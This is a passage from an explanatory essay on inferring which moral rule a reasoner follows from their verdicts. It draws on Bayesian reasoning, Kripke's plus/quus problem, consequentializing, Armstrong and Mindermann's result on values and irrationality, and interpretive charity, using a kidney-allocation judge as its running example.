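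Both rules forbid all three acts, but the examples are more likely under the narrower one. If each example is drawn independently and at random from everything the rule forbids, a particular case has a 1 in 4 chance of being drawn under the narrow rule and a 1 in 8 chance under the broad one. The chance of drawing these three examples is then (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the broad one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the broad rule were in force, it would be surprising that none of the examples was a case of allowing harm.

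By Bayes' theorem, the new nurse should multiply these odds by the odds she gave the rules beforehand. If she first thought the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one, she should now favour the narrow one by 2 to 1.

In "Rational Learners and Moral Rules" (2016), Nichols and colleagues found that adults who learned unfamiliar rules from examples generalised in roughly this way. They used the result to answer the argument that moral distinctions must be innate because nobody teaches them to children. Most of the wrongs that adults point out to a child are things someone did, so the child could infer, without being told, that the rules mainly concern doing harm rather than allowing it. This shows that the distinction could be learned, which weakens the argument. It is less clear that children do learn it this way, since the adults in the experiments already knew the distinction.

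The 8 to 1 figure depends on how the examples were chosen. If the observer himself picks three cases of causing harm and the judge condemns all three, he learns nothing about which rule she follows, because both rules predict those verdicts with certainty. To tell the rules apart, he should ask her about a nurse who ignored an alarm.

This method handles noisy answers more naturally than the others here, because the observer can include the chance of error in the calculation. Suppose 10 per cent of the reported violations are mistakes, equally likely to be any of the eight cases. Three examples of causing harm then favour the narrow rule by about 6.9 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. If the fourth example is a nurse who ignored an alarm, the odds fall to about 0.7 to 1, slightly in favour of the broad rule. If the observer had not allowed for mistakes, that one example would have ruled out the narrow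 rule, even if it was itself a mistake.

The method can choose only among rules the observer has thought of. If the judge actually condemns whatever would upset the patient's family, comparing "causing" with "causing or allowing" will only identify the better of two wrong rules. Ready-made theories may be poor candidates too. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024) tested three questionnaires for matching users with moral theories such as utilitarianism, and found all three equally inaccurate. The study had only 20 participants, so it is weak evidence. An observer can guard against relying on a poor candidate by checking whether his favoured rule predicts verdicts he did not use to choose it.

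## Can answers alone settle which rule a reasoner follows?

An observer may find a rule that predicts every answer the kidney judge gives, including answers the observer did not use to choose the rule. Other rules will fit the same answers just as well, which philosophers call underdetermination. Further questions can eliminate some of these other rules, but the rest will match the observer's rule in every case the observer could describe.

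### Plus and quus

The best-known version of the problem is in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where the philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because she has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus. As Sider explains in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Plus and quus give the same result for every sum she had done before.

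She may reply that she was following a general instruction, not copying a list of examples. But she has also applied the words of that instruction only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can reinterpret them in the same way.

A moral version is easy to construct. Suppose the judge has decided 200 pairs and always chose the patient who had waited longer, and that nobody in those pairs had waited more than 12 years. Two rules fit all 200 choices:

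- **Plain rule:** the kidney goes to whoever has waited longer.
- **Capped rule:** the kidney goes to whoever has waited longer if both have waited 12 years or less, and otherwise to the younger patient.

The observer now describes a 64-year-old who has waited 13 years and a 40-year-old who has waited five. The plain rule favours the 64-year-old and the capped rule favours the 40-year-old. If the judge chooses the 64-year-old, the observer can discard the capped rule, but not a similar rule with a cap of 14 or 15 years. More than one rule will fit the judge's answers, however many the observer collects.

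Kripke admitted that the sceptic's suggestion about quus was "absolutely wild". The capped rule is less wild, since someone who has been ill for 13 years may be too frail to benefit much from a transplant. Sensible moral rules often have exceptions that make no difference until an unusual case arises. An observer who always prefers the simplest rule will therefore probably misidentify moral rules more often than arithmetical ones.

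Kripke's sceptic supposes that the woman can remember everything she has ever done or thought, and asks which of those facts made it true that she meant plus. The challenge is therefore about more than how little an observer knows. If the woman can't find such a fact, the sceptic concludes that there was none. Similarly, if the judge had never thought about anyone who had waited 13 years, perhaps nothing settled which of the two rules she was following.

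A natural reply is that she was following the plain rule because she would have chosen the 64-year-old if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems for this kind of reply. Some sums are too long for any human brain, so nobody is disposed to answer them correctly. People can also be disposed to make mistakes. And what a person means by "plus" seems to determine how she *should* answer, not just how she will.

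The problem of long sums matters little here, because the judge could read any file a hospital might send her. The problem of mistakes is more serious. The encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If what she means depends only on how she is disposed to answer, then she means some function other than addition, and 28 is correct. Similarly, if the judge passes over patients with foreign names whenever she is in a hurry, her dispositions alone do not show whether she is breaking her rule or following a rule with an ugly exception.

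The philosopher Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers people are stably disposed to give in normal conditions, when they are not drunk, exhausted or badly hung over. This would help with the hurried judge but not with Smith, who forgets to carry even when she is rested.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that some rules are better candidates than others because following them involves going on in the same way. Adding large numbers is like adding small ones, whereas quadding them means doing something different. So unless something in the woman's mind points to quaddition, she means addition. This is a reasonable way to choose between plus and quus, but it is harder to apply to the judge. Whether the capped rule treats long and short waits differently without good reason depends on which differences between patients are morally relevant, and the judge and the observer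 may disagree about that.

### Evidence of what guides a reasoner

Some rules give the same verdict in every possible case but involve different steps. Suppose Nora and Beth both give a weight of 0.10 to each life-year and 0.50 to each dependent. Nora works out a total score for each patient and picks the patient with the higher score. Beth takes the differences between the patients in life-years and dependents, weights each difference, adds them, and picks the patient the sum favours. Their verdicts always match, because subtracting one total from the other gives the same result as adding up the weighted differences.

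Both methods fit both women's verdicts, but each guides only the woman who uses it. Quine said that anyone who claims a person is guided by an unspoken rule must connect that guidance with something observable besides the verdicts. For grammar, he suggested looking at which inferences or rearrangements of a sentence a speaker accepts. The observer could give Nora and Beth one file in the morning, take it back, and give them the other in the afternoon. Nora would need to remember only one number from the morning, while Beth would need to remember each of the first patient's features.

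The linguist could also ask native speakers which grammar they follow, but Quine thought this would be circular. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. If the linguist doesn't know what would make one division the real one, he learns little by asking native speakers which is real, because he doesn't understand his own question. This worry differs from the worry that people misreport their rules, because it would arise even if everyone were honest and perceptive.

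The observer can escape the circle by first defining what it means for a rule to guide someone. If a rule guides Nora when she carries out its steps, then "Do you give each patient a score?" is an ordinary question that she may answer correctly or incorrectly. Whether linguists can do the same for grammar is disputed. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that the general consensus is that Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms. King disagrees, but argues that Chomsky's kind of linguistics can survive them.

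### The same verdicts for different reasons

Moral theories can also match in all their verdicts while giving different reasons for them. Consequentialists hold, roughly, that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Other philosophers think people should sometimes fulfil duties, such as keeping promises, even when breaking them would have better results. To *consequentialize* a duty-based theory is to recast it as one that ranks outcomes. The method in *Consequentializing moral theories* is to take whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether acts are right, and treat it as relevant to how outcomes rank.

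The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. A consequentialist can't explain this just by counting broken promises as bad, because two are worse than one. But she can rank outcomes from Abe's point of view, placing the one in which he breaks his promise below the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs. She then agrees with the defender of duties about what Abe should do, but she explains it by the ranking, while the defender explains it by the promise.

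The same method also works in reverse. On one interpretation of Kant's ethics, acts are right if they show proper respect for humanity. Someone who adds that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain will reach all the same verdicts as a utilitarian, but for a Kantian reason.

Abe may keep a promise because he owes it to a friend, or because he has compared two outcomes and prefers one. These are different processes, even if they always lead to the same act. The philosopher Jamie Dreier argues that theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are only different notations, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but this is hard to accept as a claim about reasoners.

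Some sets of verdicts are harder to recast. Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that some theories have no consequentialist version. One example is a theory with dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, since a consequentialist normally permits whichever act has the top-ranked outcome. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* replies that there are at least five ways to construct a consequentialist version of such a theory.

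Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, separate a theory's verdicts from its reasons. The verdicts specify which options are permissible in each situation. The reasons specify which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. Different sets of reasons often produce exactly the same verdicts.

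Verdicts can still reveal something about the reasons. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. When there is a big, a medium and a small piece, he may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, he may take only the small one. No ranking of the pieces can produce both verdicts, because the medium and small pieces would have to tie in the first case but not in the second. So the guest's choice must depend on which other pieces are available.

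One could keep the ranking by treating "the medium piece when a bigger one is available" as a separate option. But if every option includes a full description of its alternatives, a ranking can fit any set of verdicts, so it explains none of them. So what observers can learn from verdicts depends partly on how they describe the options.

### Opposite values, identical behaviour

What a person does depends on what she values and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot separate the two using behaviour alone. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

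A function *R* represents a person's values by giving each act in each situation a number. A "planner" *p* turns those values into behaviour, with whatever skill or bias the person has. The observer knows *p*(*R*), which is what the person would do in every situation, and wants to find *p* and *R*. If the judge always chooses the patient who would gain more years of life, at least four explanations fit those choices.

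| What she values | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Saving as many years of life as possible | She picks the best option by her own values |
| Saving as few years of life as possible | She picks the worst option by her own values |
| Nothing | She has fixed habits that do not depend on her values |
| Giving exactly the answers she gives | She picks the best option by her own values |

Let −*p* be the planner that treats any values as if they were their opposite. A judge with planner −*p* and values −*R* wants to save few years, but she behaves just like the sincere judge, who has planner *p* and values *R*, because −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*). Asking her what she wants won't help, because her answer is also behaviour. Since she always acts against her wishes, she would say that she wanted to save many years.

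The usual choice model assumes that people tend to choose the option they score higher. Without this assumption, an observer could reverse the sign of every weight, suppose that people tend to choose the lower-scoring option, and fit the answers equally well. Even with the assumption, the weights are confounded with noise.

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the sincere judge and her opposite are almost equally simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

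They also prove that the explanations in the table's last two rows are about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce what she does, and these two contain hardly anything else. The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large they were. If so, preferring simpler explanations would lead to the wrong answer. That the true explanation is longer is only a plausible conjecture, but the proof about opposite values does not depend on it.

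Someone who always acts against a supposed wish seems not to have that wish. But this is a claim about what wishes are, and the observer can't derive it from a record of the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational, and conclude that people must share some such assumptions.

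### Four explanations of wavering

Suppose patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has two more dependents, and a judge chooses A half the time. Four kinds of explanation fit this pattern. She may follow one rule with noise, giving the two considerations fixed weights that happen to balance. She may have changed her rule, for example by deciding that years matter more than dependents. She may have two competing rules, "choose whoever gains more years" and "choose whoever has more dependents", and be equally likely to use either. Or she may have no rule and answer at random.

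The observer can tell these apart by repeating the question over several weeks and changing the patients. For one rule with noise, the table uses the same weights as Nora's and Beth's.

| | Original pair, over several weeks | A gains 25 more years, B has two more dependents | A gains 25 more years and has two more dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule with noise | A and B in no particular order | A 82% of the time | A 97% of the time |
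| A rule that changed | B at first, then A | B at first, then A | Always A |
| Two competing rules | A and B, perhaps in runs | A 50% of the time | Always A |
| No rule | A and B in no particular order | A 50% of the time | A 50% of the time |

Raising A's advantage from 10 years to 25 should sway a judge who weighs the considerations against each other, but not one who switches between strict rules. If a judge then chooses A in 16 of 20 answers, that result is about 46 times as likely under one rule with noise as under two competing rules, assuming the answers are independent.

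A judge with competing rules may also keep to one of them for a whole afternoon. If she does, her answers to ten different pairs that set years against dependents will all favour years or all favour dependents. A judge with one noisy rule would answer this way in only about one in 500 sessions if the ten pairs were evenly balanced.

Any finite list of answers fits some rule, even if the answers came from tossing a coin. So "no rule" can only mean that no rule based on the patients' features predicts the judge's future answers better than chance.

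Existing experiments count against two of these explanations. The steady answers to easy kidney choices suggest that most people were following some rule, and the repeated reversals on sacrificial dilemmas suggest that most had not permanently switched to a new rule. People may still be following one rule with noise or several competing rules, since either would make them waver more when a choice involves trade-offs.

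How an observer should use a judge's answers depends on why they are inconsistent. If the judge has changed her rule for a good reason, the observer should rely on her latest answers. If her rule is fixed and her answers are noisy, he should use all of them. If she is still forming a view, he should keep asking. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose answers and fitted weights were both less steady decided faster than people whose answers alone were less steady. The faster group may have been careless, or may just have treated each pair as a separate problem. Because choices alone can't settle this, Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people about their reasons.

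### Prediction, new cases and interference

If the observer were only guessing, his chance of correctly predicting 20 new choices, each equally likely to go either way, would be about one in a million. But his success would not show whether the judge follows the plain rule or the capped rule, because the two predict the same choices unless someone has waited more than 12 years. It also would not show whether she scores patients, as Nora does, or compares them, as Beth does.

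Asking about cases where rival rules disagree is more efficient, since a single question about the 64-year-old can distinguish the plain rule from the capped one. The observer should also ask other people to suggest rivals he may have missed, and test the reasoner on the kinds of patients to whom he plans to apply the rule. A hospital needs to eliminate only the rivals that would lead to different decisions about its patients, so one that never sees waits of more than 12 years can safely ignore the difference between the plain and capped rules.

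When two rules give the same verdict in every case, the observer has to interfere with how the reasoner reaches those verdicts. To find out whether Abe keeps his promise because of a duty or because of how he ranks outcomes, the observer could give him a good argument that nobody should mind breaking his own promise more than he minds two other people breaking theirs. If Abe accepts this and changes his verdict, he was probably relying on the ranking. If he accepts it and still keeps his promise, the duty is a better explanation. But the argument might change how Abe thinks instead of revealing how he thought before, or he might keep the promise out of habit.

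Interference does not solve the problem of opposite values. An observer who could watch the judge's brain might discover that she calculates years of life rather than just following fixed habits. But he would still need an assumption about what wanting is before he could say that she wants the number of years to be large.

### Interpretive charity

Donald Davidson argued that we can't understand anyone's words without assuming that most of her beliefs are true and fit together, by our own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis distinguished two assumptions an interpreter should make. One is that a person believes and wants roughly what she ought to, given her experience. The other is that her beliefs and desires make sense of what she does.

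Together these assumptions rule out a judge who wants to save few years of life but always saves many, because her values are bad and her behaviour doesn't fit them. The assumptions conflict when someone behaves badly. If a judge always gives the kidney to the patient who will benefit least, an observer who is charitable about her values will tend to think she means well but is incompetent, while one who is charitable about her competence will tend to think she means harm.

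Charity is also a problem in a study of consistency, because a charitable observer assumes some of the consistency he wants to measure. Suppose the judge says on Monday that A has the stronger claim and on Thursday that B does. A very charitable observer might decide that by "stronger" she meant more urgent on Monday and more deserving on Thursday. If he explains away every contradiction like this, he will find her consistent whatever she says.

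He can limit the problem by using easy cases to work out what her words mean and what she broadly wants, then keeping to that interpretation when he counts contradictions in hard cases. He would have to assume that she is consistent about easy questions, such as whether a kidney should give someone 20 more years of life or 10 when all else is equal. He could still discover that she often contradicts herself about patients as closely matched as A and B.
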